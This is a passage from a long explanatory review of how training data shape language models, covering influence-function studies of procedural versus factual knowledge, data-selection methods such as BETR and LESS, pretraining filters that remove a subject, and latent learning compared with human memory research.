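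They did find documents that explained the method. Pages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether the same documents influenced different questions. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. A correlation near 1 means that the documents that helped with one question also helped with the other. The table shows how many pairs within each type had a higher correlation than any pair made up of one question of that type and one of the other comparison questions.

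| Type of question | Model | Pairs above this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Influence therefore carried over between questions in three of the four reasoning sets. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation among the linear equations to superficial similarities.

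Their argument for procedural knowledge relies on influence scores, which identify documents that contributed to an answer. When a model recalls a fact, these documents often state it, so the scores can detect retrieval. When a model reasons, the documents rarely state the results, even though some documents in the sample do. Instead, they demonstrate the procedure and contribute to answers to many questions that require it. The models must therefore have learned the procedure from such documents.

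### Would stored results have shown up?

For slopes and equations, the missing answers are weak evidence, because the sample contained few answers to find. When Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of it, they found results for only three steps of these problems in documents ranked below the top 500. The sums are a better test because, for 13 of the 20, the researchers did find the result of a step in documents ranked below the top 500.

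However, documents with such results did not generally rank low. In another count for the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents that contained the result of a step were among the 1,000 most influential for that question, compared with 35 of the 73 documents that stated a fact. Almost none would be there by chance. The count seems to include some documents from the earlier search of the top ranks, which would inflate both shares, but it does not suggest that stored results are irrelevant.

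Two of these documents show why the count is hard to interpret. For (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was an order-of-operations worksheet that happened to include the step 5 − 3 = 2. The worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums, so it was probably influential because it demonstrated the method. A list of number puzzles that stated 5 + 4 = 9 ranked only 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2.

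Documents that state an answer could also be influential as a group even if none ranks high individually, since a large corpus may contain thousands of statements that 7 − 4 = 3. Obscure facts are much easier to trace because few documents state them. The difference between facts and sums may therefore be partly due to how often each is stated.

The number of possible slope questions is a simpler reason to think the models don't look up complete answers. With coordinates below 100, about eight million combinations of two points give a whole-number slope. No ordinary corpus would contain most of them as worked problems, yet both models solved at least 80% of a test set. They could still have stored the result of each subtraction, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. So a model could apply a general method for slopes while looking up the arithmetic at each step.

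### Method, wording or format?

The models might be learning how to write out a solution, rather than how to calculate the slope, from documents that influence many slope questions. To rule this out, Ruis and colleagues added control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the smaller model, the influence scores for this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for real slope questions, compared with 0.32 between the real slope questions.

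The controls show that a shared topic is not enough to produce the effect. They are less effective at separating the method from its presentation, because most of the control answers are much shorter than a worked solution. Presentation clearly affects the correlations. Two slope solutions with identical steps and layout had a correlation of 0.89. Two others used the same formula and reached the same answer, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was only 0.55. Two unrelated factual answers reached 0.63, apparently because both were short and put the answer in quotation marks.

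This problem is made worse because a score measures a document's influence on the probability of the whole answer, including every word of explanation. A token that the model is almost certain of, such as the "3" after "7 − 4 =", adds little to the score, while a choice between several ways to begin a sentence can add much more. The score can therefore depend much more on how the model phrases a solution than on whether it gets the numbers right. Ruis and colleagues note that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations.

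One could score only the tokens that contain results, using the log-odds gradient that Yu and colleagues proposed for well-learned tokens. One could also have a model solve the same problem in several formats and different problems in the same format. If the method matters most, influence should carry over between formats but not between methods.

The finding about code has a similar weakness. Ruis and colleagues count Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as a source of code. Its pages were 50 to 62 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers, and among the top documents for the control questions. Code affects the models' worked solutions, but these counts don't show that it teaches reasoning.

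### A few documents or many?

If a model looks up an answer, a few training documents should influence it strongly, whereas if it applies a procedure, many documents should each have a small influence. Ruis and colleagues report results that fit this prediction. After they divided each influence score by the answer's total uncertainty (the sum of −log p over its tokens), individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. But individual documents also had more influence on control questions than on reasoning, even though the control answers were already in the prompt, so recall of stored facts can't be the only cause of the difference. The length of the reasoning answers could explain some of it, because a document that helps with one sentence of a long solution may not help with the rest.

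Another result contradicts the prediction. For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many documents before memorising it, but they also consider noise a possible cause. For the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was about a lunar eclipse in 1946 and had no apparent connection with slopes.

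Taken together, the results are better evidence about what the influential documents contain than about how many of them a model needs.

### Sample, accuracy and estimator

The sample covers only part of the training data, so the models might rely on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and affected many questions in similar ways. It is especially unlikely for small sums, which are widespread. The sample is less useful for checking whether a model has memorised an unusual problem from a single source.

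A document can also make a solution more probable without affecting whether its final number is right, so Ruis and colleagues used retraining to test whether influence scores also reflect effects on accuracy. They fine-tuned an earlier 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 reading questions, many of which required counting or arithmetic. Removing the 2,000 most influential examples reduced accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. The scores therefore identify examples that matter for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The researchers did not repeat the test with pretraining documents, which would require far more computation.

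A more basic limitation for this question is that the estimator covers only the MLP layers and treats attention as fixed, although a method may depend on attention to bring the right numbers together. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. If a model learns a general method by forming such a circuit, the documents that led to it may not score highly.

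The study also covers only simple arithmetic and algebra, where each type of problem has a standard method that textbooks and websites explain. Legal or medical reasoning often has no such method, and the documents that help with it may be harder to recognise. Ruis and colleagues claim only that reasoning from procedures seems possible in principle, and that models can still retrieve answers they have seen often enough.

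### Training on procedures first

Stronger evidence would come from changing the training data and observing the effect. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, did this by training models on abstract sequences before any ordinary text. Simple programs generated the sequences, which contained no facts about the world. Depending on the sequence, the model had to match nested brackets, sort a list, remove duplicates from a list, or predict the next state of a row of cells that changed by a fixed rule.

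Jiang and colleagues first tested tiny two-layer models on separate skills. In one test, the model read 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was about 10% for a model trained only on this task and 98% for one trained on bracket sequences first. Other sequences helped with other skills, such as addition. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each sequence, so it came from the sequences' rules and not from which symbols appeared.

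Larger models also learned more efficiently from real data. After training on 2.1 million tokens of abstract sequences, a model needed 55% of the usual web text and 67% of the usual code to reach the same loss. After 10.4 million abstract tokens, models needed 86% of the usual data on a set of mathematics questions. The benefits were smaller but still measurable in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and on later tasks such as writing short programs.

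To find which layers produced these benefits, Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the MLPs from the first stage and reset the rest to random values. This extended a test on small models from *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In that test, a model that had learned to copy sequences scored 18.8% on the task with pairs of symbols when it kept all its weights, but 99% when it kept only its attention layers. Apparently the attention layers had learned something general, but what the MLPs had learned was specific to copying and interfered with the new task.

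Attention was usually more useful for algorithmic tasks and pure code. For ordinary language, keeping the MLPs worked better and reduced the web text needed from 55% to 42%. This result complicates the idea that MLPs store facts and attention carries out procedures, because the abstract sequences contained no facts to store. It also means an influence function restricted to MLPs would miss some of the most transferable effects of training on procedures.

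Better-scaled starting weights could explain some of the gains. Shinnick and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any structure. Most of the benefit disappeared on addition and the task with pairs of symbols. A substantial part remained on sorting and language modelling, so the gains on those two tasks did not depend entirely on what the model had learned about the rules.

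These experiments show that training data can improve a model's performance on a task without containing any answers to it, but not that Cohere's models solve slope problems with a method learned from web pages. The abstract sequences made later training more effective, but the models still had to learn each task from further examples. To test the claim by Ruis and colleagues more directly, researchers could invent an operation on numbers, then train one model on explanations of the rule and another on a list of results. If explanations teach a method, the first model should do better on numbers that appear in neither set.

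### Problems that need both

Many questions require both facts and a method. To say how much taller Mount Everest is than Mont Blanc, a model has to recall two heights and subtract one from the other. A model that can do each part separately can still get the question wrong, as the failed comparisons of people's majors showed.

A model can recall a method as well as a fact. The larger Cohere model began many of its solutions by writing that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. It may have memorised this formula as it would a fact, then applied it to the numbers in the question. A system can also store methods as text outside the model. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, split existing worked solutions into 32 million short entries, each pairing a smaller question with a way to solve it. Retrieving relevant entries into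 the prompt improved results on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding more than retrieving ordinary documents or whole solutions did.

Recalling a fact also depends on a general ability, which in Anya's case the model learned from other people's biographies. An influence ranking with her own biography at the top would therefore make the answer look more like simple retrieval than it was.

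For mixed questions, researchers could score the influence of training documents on each part of a written answer separately. In the Everest example, the documents that influence the two heights should be specific to those mountains, while the ones that influence the subtraction should also help with questions about the lengths of rivers or the ages of buildings. A single score for the whole answer would combine these effects and could make it look as if the model had only recalled facts or only applied a procedure.

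## What makes training data relevant to a task

A web page that explains how to calculate slopes can help a model answer a slope question even if the page never states the answer. Relevance to a task must therefore mean more than containing the answer. Researchers measure it in three ways:

- Resemblance is how similar a document is to examples of the task, in wording or subject.
- Estimated influence is how much a method such as an influence function predicts that the document lowers the loss on the task.
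- Measured effect is how much performance changes when researchers train one model with the data and another without them.

The only direct way to observe whether training data are relevant to a task is to compare a model trained with them to one trained without them. The result depends on what replaces the data. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the comparison shows whether the data are more useful for the task than their replacement.

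These measures can disagree. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and others (2025) ranked a small model's training documents by their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the high scores came from common function words or from isolated tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence estimates contained useful information, but adding them up over whole documents hid it.

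### Ranking documents by resemblance

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, select pretraining data for ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their method, BETR, has four steps:

1. Take a sample of 10 million web documents and over 14,000 benchmark examples, leaving out the questions used for the final test.
2. Turn each document and example into a vector with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors.
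3. For each example, rank all the sampled documents by similarity. Score each document by the best rank that any example gives it.
4. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, run it on the whole collection, and keep the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one example. Scoring documents by their average closeness to all the examples instead lowered average benchmark accuracy from 62.2% to 58.2%, probably because a document that helps with one question can be irrelevant to most of the others.

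With equal compute, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens chosen by BETR averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks. The same size of model averaged 63.3% with unselected text and 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. BETR needed about 55% as much compute to match DCLM-Baseline and 21% as much to match unselected text. Its advantage over existing filters was larger on a second collection of web text.

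Selecting by resemblance does not always work this well. Matlin and colleagues cite studies of smaller models in which selecting documents by their similarity to a reference corpus, or by similarity between ready-made embeddings, worked no better than selecting at random. BETR's results also depend on which text the documents are chosen to resemble. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text that resembled Wikipedia, average accuracy was 55.9%, about the same as the 56.0% without selection. Text that resembled a set of mathematics problems gave 60.4%, even though most of the ten benchmarks test general knowledge, common sense or language. Similarity of subject was a poor guide to usefulness here, as it was with the abstract sequences that made later training more efficient. The mathematics problems may have led the method to pages that explain things or answer questions.

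### What happens to the other tasks

Selecting data for one task can make a model much worse at others. The table shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models that all trained on 140 billion tokens, chosen by BETR for different benchmarks.

| Data chosen for | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
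| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 75.1% | 42.2% | 67.0% | 58.7% |
| PIQA | 17.3% | 82.6% | 27.0% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| MMLU | 25.3% | 74.1% | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.9% |
| LAMBADA | 25.5% | 74.4% | 26.2% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| All ten benchmarks | 40.4% | 81.3% | 48.9% | 74.0% | 62.3% |

The model trained on data chosen for PIQA did little better on MMLU than guessing, which gives 25%. Its average score was also lower than that of the model trained on unselected text.

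Targeting all ten benchmarks avoids most of these losses but lowers scores on other benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues also used 39 other benchmarks to test the models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model with data chosen for the original ten averaged 44.2% on these, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. When they chose data for the 39 instead, the model scored 46.4% on those and 65.0% on the original ten, so targeting a broader set led to much smaller losses.

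### Choosing data by their gradients

Unlike selection by resemblance, gradient-based selection accounts for what the model has already learned, because it picks examples based on whether they would change this particular model in a way that helps with the task.

*LESS* (Xia and others, 2024) is an influential method for selecting fine-tuning data. It first trains the model briefly on a random part of the data, then computes and compresses a gradient for every candidate example and for a few examples of the target task. It selects the candidates whose gradients point in the direction most similar to those of the task examples, with a correction for how the Adam optimiser adjusts each weight. Xia and others found that training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected often gave better results than training on all of it.

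Later methods apply similar ideas to pretraining. Some train a small model to predict which documents will be influential, which avoids computing every gradient. They update its predictions as the main model learns. These methods share the weaknesses of influence estimates, including the problem with whole-document scores in the toxicity experiment.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers can also measure the effect of data directly by training small models on each candidate dataset. But small models may do badly at a task whichever dataset they are trained on. With most of the datasets that Mizrahi and colleagues tested, models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they had 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training.

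They therefore made predictions in two steps. For each dataset they trained 53 models of different sizes and fitted a curve that predicts the loss on each benchmark from the number of parameters and training tokens. A second curve converts this loss into accuracy. They could not simply compare the models' training losses, because a dataset of easy text gives a low loss even if the model learns little from it.

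The best dataset for a small training run may be the wrong one for a large run. At 10²⁰ operations of training compute, keeping the top 3% of the text gave the best results, but at 10²³ operations the predicted optimum was the top 30%. A small run can process only a little text, so it does best with the closest matches, whereas a large run benefits from more variety. Matlin and colleagues cite a related result in which unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text once the filtered text had to be repeated during training.

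### Past influence and future value

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining. The quantity that matters for such a decision is

value of a change to the data = performance after training on with the change − performance after training on without it

given the model's current state, the rest of the data and the remaining training budget. An influence score for a document that the model has already read estimates something else. The most influential examples so far may have taught the model something it no longer needs to practise, while others may become useful only once it has learned the prerequisites.

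For example, Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, first of a small group of people and then of the whole population. At the time of the switch, the small group's biographies would probably have ranked highly, because the models had developed their attention patterns on them, but biographies of new people were more useful by then.

An influence ranking also applies only to the training run that produced it. Matlin and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out why certain documents ranked highly, turn the explanation into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on a new corpus. The rule should beat less compute-intensive filters when both are given the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. They accept that their position fails if such rules can't do this. They report no new experiments, and the toxicity study doesn't meet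 their standard, because its test on larger models reused the same text and did not count the compute used to calculate influence.

This is a good standard for people who choose training data, but it is too narrow for attribution in general. An accurate explanation of why a model outputs "Meta" as Anya's employer would be worth having even if a classifier that needs little compute were better at selecting the model's next training data.

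### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influential example might also be useful in a way that changing its weight doesn't reveal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by fine-tuning four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by influence on abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer). They took 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking and tried three interventions: deleting the examples, counting them double, or keeping each question and rewriting its response. Each time, they retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

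Deleting and double counting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting them had much larger effects in both directions. OLMo 2 7B originally declined 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting responses from the supposedly harmful end of the ranking into refusals raised this to 63.3%, while rewriting random examples the same way raised it to 50.2%. The first change also made the model decline more answerable questions, and the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

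They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives OLMo 2 7B's scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better. The model scored 0.841 without any intervention.

| Intervention | Examples ranked most helpful for refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count double | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite so that the response refuses | 0.859 | 0.844 |
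| Rewrite so that the response complies | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice lowered the score slightly, when it should have raised it. Rewriting the responses in randomly chosen examples so that they complied did a lot of damage, so the new responses account for much of the effect. Choosing the examples by influence made the effect considerably larger.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence rankings can identify which training data to change, even when deleting that data has little effect. However, rewriting data adds information that the original did not contain. It shows where new information has the most effect, which may not be where the model learned its existing behaviour. Their results are therefore better evidence about how useful influence rankings are for changing a model than about what caused its existing behaviour.

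Deletion may do so little partly because the model learned the behaviour earlier. In a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee describe removing fine-tuning examples that several attribution methods linked to traits of an OLMo 3 model, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. For most traits, this had little effect. Many of the traits also appeared after fine-tuning on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brought out behaviour the model had learned earlier in training. If so, deleting fine-tuning examples would not have removed it, whichever ones were chosen.

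### Removing a subject from pretraining

A stricter test is to remove all the text on a subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology used as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8–9% of the total. Another did the same until the final stage of training, when it used a classifier to keep documents that contained the terms but were harmless.

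With the second filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject fell from 43.0% to 34.0%, where guessing gives 25%. When the model scored each answer without seeing the other options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 26.8%. Some of the remaining accuracy on multiple-choice questions may come from clues in the options. On the original benchmark, choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but they may have missed some.

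Filtering did not harm general ability. The average over four general benchmarks was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the stricter filter and 57.9% with the looser one. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves models overall.

Fine-tuning helps show whether the knowledge was absent or merely hard to recall. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, but their accuracy remained below that of the unfiltered model. Models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it recovered quickly, even when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. This suggests that suppression left much of the knowledge in the weights, while filtering largely prevented the models from storing it.

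The filtered models could still use the same kind of information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI, which led the project, reports in its *Deep Ignorance* post that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test mainly measures reading. Even so, it separates two kinds of relevance. The models needed the removed documents to answer from memory, but they had learned from other text how to read and apply such information.

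Removing a whole subject from the training data had a clearer effect than removing single facts. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about particular facts, the retrained model still got about 60% of those facts right. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject, including most of the related text from which a model could have worked out an answer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can learn from many documents.

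It is uncertain how far the result extends to larger models. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains, as models in earlier experiments inferred an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. O'Brien says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic has reported similar results but OpenAI's were negative, and that the two are hard to reconcile. More selective filters may reduce the loss of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this can tolerate label errors with enough pretraining compute.

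### When the task comes later

All these methods need a task to start from, whether it is given as examples to compare documents with, a query whose loss they can estimate, or a test to run after retraining. But when developers choose pretraining data, many of the tasks people will later give the model don't exist yet.

In the referee test, for example, Anya's old job at Meta becomes relevant only when someone complains about Meta. Her biography doesn't resemble the complaint, and no benchmark would have given a developer a reason to keep it in the training data. If the model learns about her job anyway, this is latent learning, because no current task requires that fact.

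Even once the task exists, measuring the influence of training data or removing it can fail to show that it is relevant. If a model can recall Anya's job but doesn't use it when choosing a referee, it will choose the same one whether or not it was trained on her biography. The biography's measured effect on the choice is zero, and the relevance of her job shows only when the prompt includes it.

For the same reason, the stable general scores in *Deep Ignorance* don't show that the removed documents were useless for everything else. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. In principle, a developer would want to estimate

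expected value of a document = sum over possible tasks of (probability that the task arises × effect of the document on it)

Each of these terms is tiny for Anya's biography. A filter that removes millions of such documents could still do a lot of harm in total, but the harm could be spread so thinly across different tasks that no benchmark detects it.

Choosing training data for many different tasks offers some protection against losing accuracy on tasks that weren't targeted. In experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, accuracy on ten untargeted benchmarks stayed flat as the number of target benchmarks grew from one to five, then rose as they added more, up to 39. But those ten benchmarks resemble other existing tests, so this is only weak evidence about tasks that nobody has thought of. A better test would be to select the data first, then write new problems that depend on facts in the discarded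 documents, and compare models trained with and without those documents.

Developers could also keep discarded documents in a searchable collection, since models can use information in their context even if they never stored it. This would help with the complaint only if the model looked up where the candidates had worked. A model that has stored Anya's job but doesn't use that fact may also fail to look it up.

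## How far models differ from human learners

A colleague who once chatted with Anya about her old job at Meta might remember it years later, when a complaint against Meta needs a referee. Nothing required the colleague to learn it at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that current AI systems mostly fail at it, and that this may be one reason they need so much more data than people do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

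1. Animals and people learn things their current task does not need, and use them when a later task does.
2. Models that learn only by adjusting their weights mostly don't. They learn what helps with the training task, and apply it later only if the new task cues it directly or by association.
3. The same models can often use the same information flexibly when it is in their prompt.
4. Episodic memory, which is memory of particular past experiences, lets people bring an experience back and examine it afresh. A model that could bring the relevant training text back into its prompt should therefore close part of the gap.

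The paper's experiments involve only models. For animals and people, Lampinen and colleagues rely on earlier research, and some studies show that people perform worse than the argument requires.

### Rats in mazes

Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929 to describe rats that seemed to learn a maze without a reward. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave one group of rats food in a maze every day, a second group none, and a third group none until day 11. The rats without food improved only somewhat over the first ten days. But once the third group began to find food, it matched and then outperformed the group that had always found it.

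Those rats had evidently learned the layout before they had much reason to use it. Another experiment, which Tolman discussed in 1948, is closer to the case of Anya's job because the rats' goal changed. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they later returned to the maze, the hungry rats rushed to the food and the thirsty ones to the water.

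A rat's current task is harder to identify than a model's, because developers choose the loss that a model's training lowers and nobody chose one for the rat. If rats have a general drive to explore, learning where the water is may have been part of their task all along. Some of the difference between rats and models could then come from what their tasks lead them to learn rather than from how they store it.

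### Two memory systems

The idea that episodic memory helps comes from the theory of complementary learning systems. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) developed it in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* to explain a pattern of amnesia. Surgeons had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He could hardly remember anything that happened after the operation. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of such damage, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Animals show the same pattern over a shorter period. In two studies, rats that suffered the damage within a day of an experience later performed at chance when tested on that experience, while rats damaged later did much better.

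McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain has two systems that learn at different speeds. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections slightly with each experience and so gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed record of a single experience. When part of that experience comes up again, the hippocampus fills in the rest and reinstates the original pattern of activity in the neocortex. It can also reinstate the pattern during rest or sleep. Each reinstatement changes the neocortex a little, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

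In one example, someone at a grandfather's 70th birthday party watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. At first the hippocampus ties Armstrong's words to the party. If the person recalls the words in many other settings, the neocortex eventually retains them without the link to the party. Models trained on shuffled biographies similarly learned to connect Anya's employer to her name once the surrounding details varied.

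They argued, however, that two systems are needed because of interference, in which a network that learns one new thing quickly can disrupt what it has already learned. For example, fine-tuning a model on new people damaged its stored biographies of earlier ones. The neocortex avoids this by learning slowly, with new memories mixed in among old ones. Lampinen and colleagues add that a reinstated experience can also serve purposes it did not serve at the time.

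Research on amnesia provides some support for this. People with hippocampal damage can still learn skills such as tracing a figure they see in a mirror, but McClelland and colleagues report the view that such learning is inflexible and affects behaviour most when the later task closely matches the original one. The evidence on latent learning is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 1968 study that found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage and a 1982 study that found some. Episodic memory is probably only part of what supports latent learning.

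The neocortex is also not a very close match for a model's weights. In the 1995 theory, changes in the neocortex make it easier to recall a whole pattern from any fragment of it. A next-token model learns only to predict the next token from the text before it. Some differences from human learners that seem to come from lacking a hippocampus may therefore come from how developers train the weights.

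### When a model can recite a rule but not apply it

Suppose a model trains on a text followed by a question about it and the right answer, and has learned from other texts how to answer another kind of question. Lampinen and colleagues predict that the model can answer that other kind of question about the first text when the text is in its prompt, but usually not when the text is missing. Their example is a model that trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" only with the question "Who did Plato teach?"

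| Question | Is the sentence in the prompt? | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | yes | right |
| Who did Plato teach? | no | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | yes | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | no | usually wrong |

A model that behaves this way has stored the sentence and can reverse sentences like it, but it can't recall the sentence and reverse it at the same time. Putting the sentence in the prompt changes the case in the last row to the case in the row above.

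To test the prediction, Lampinen and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial data. One dataset contained 4,096 codebooks, each translating the same 40 input symbols into some of 128 output symbols. For each codebook, the model was trained on one document with only the definition, 64 with only encoded messages, and 64 with both. Some codebooks had entries that appeared in the definitions but never in a message.

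The trained model could recite those definitions and encode new messages that used the other entries. It could also encode messages that used the held-out entries when the definition was in the prompt, but without the definition it got almost none of those entries right.

The second dataset tested reversal with invented facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies "fep are meeker than dax". The model trained on 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the examples gave a fact and its reverse together. The model could reverse a fact in its prompt, but it failed almost completely on the 200 reversals missing from its training data.

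### Bringing the right text back

Lampinen and colleagues then gave models what they call oracle retrieval, in which the researchers choose a relevant document so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. During both training and testing, they placed at least one relevant training document in the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones. With this help, models did very well on both the unused codebook entries and the missing reversals.

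The control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Models did not improve on the missing reversals when the retrieved documents were irrelevant, so extra text in the prompt was not enough. Training on much larger batches without retrieval did not improve results on either dataset.

Retrieval worked well only if the model had also learned from its training data how to use its context. When the researchers left out the examples that gave a fact and its reverse together, models with oracle retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. A similar change to the codebook data reduced success on the unused entries to about 6%. The relevant document was in the prompt in both cases, so an episodic memory would be of little use to a model that had not already learned in training how to use one.

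The third experiment put an agent in mazes modelled on the ones for rats. Each maze contained 20 objects, and 15 of them served as goals during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to find them. It could see only the five-by-five square of positions around it. One version of the agent learned from rewards and images in 3,072 mazes, and another learned to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller mazes drawn in text characters. The agents that learned from rewards also had to reconstruct what they saw, so a failure can't simply mean that they ignored the objects.

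Retrieving past episodes raised success on the five unused objects in both versions, but success remained far lower than on the trained goals. Agents without retrieval did not score close to zero, because they could find some objects just by exploring. Retrieval helped the imitating agent only when the retrieved routes began at or near its current position. The version that learned from rewards needed many mazes. When the researchers reduced the number from 3,072 to 100, it did not do well on the unused objects even with retrieval.

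These results support the claim about small models well, but they are weaker evidence about memory in general because the retrieved document often makes the task easy. For example, to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", a model only has to find the sentence in the prompt that mentions Aristotle and copy the other name.

### Do people remember in both directions?

The reversal test matters for the comparison with people only if people can use what they learn in either direction. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, tested this with pairs of nouns. Fifteen students studied lists of 12 pairs, such as "journey" and "worship", reading each pair aloud from left to right as it appeared on a screen for two seconds at a time. After an unrelated task, they saw one word from each pair and had to recall the other. They recalled 56.9% of the missing words when shown the first word of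 a pair and 56.5% when shown the second.

Equal averages don't prove that a pair is one memory. The students might have formed two separate links, one in each direction, that happened to be equally strong on average. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice and measured how well the first result predicted the second, using a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (both × neither − first only × second only) / (both × neither + first only × second only)

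Here "both" is the number of pairs a student recalled on both tests, and the other terms are counted the same way. Suppose a student recalls 50 pairs on both tests, 35 on neither, 10 only on the first and 5 only on the second. Then Q is (1,750 − 50) / (1,750 + 50), or about 0.94. If the two results were unrelated, Q would be zero.

If people form separate links, success in one direction should predict success in the same direction better than success in the other. It did not, as Q averaged 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when they went in opposite directions. Other influences, such as students paying more attention to some pairs than to others, could have raised both numbers, so the comparison between them matters more than their size. In contrast, models trained on next-token prediction can recall a fact almost perfectly in one direction and almost never in the other.

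The symmetry has limits, though. When people recall a list of words in any order, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the next on the list as to the one before. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled words better forwards than backwards even when the list had only three words. People may also have separate forward and backward links between words with related meanings, and be able to strengthen one more than the other, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Why we don’t serve “cheese and macaroni”*, which discusses research by Popov et al. (2019).

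Recall can become asymmetric even for pairs of unrelated words. In one older procedure, students repeatedly see the first word and have to produce the second before it appears, which is a lot like next-token prediction. They then recall the second word from the first better than the first from the second. According to the explanation Kahana reports, the practice makes the second word easier to produce in general. In an earlier study by Horowitz and colleagues, recall became symmetric again when both words served as a cue in some pairs and as an answer in others.

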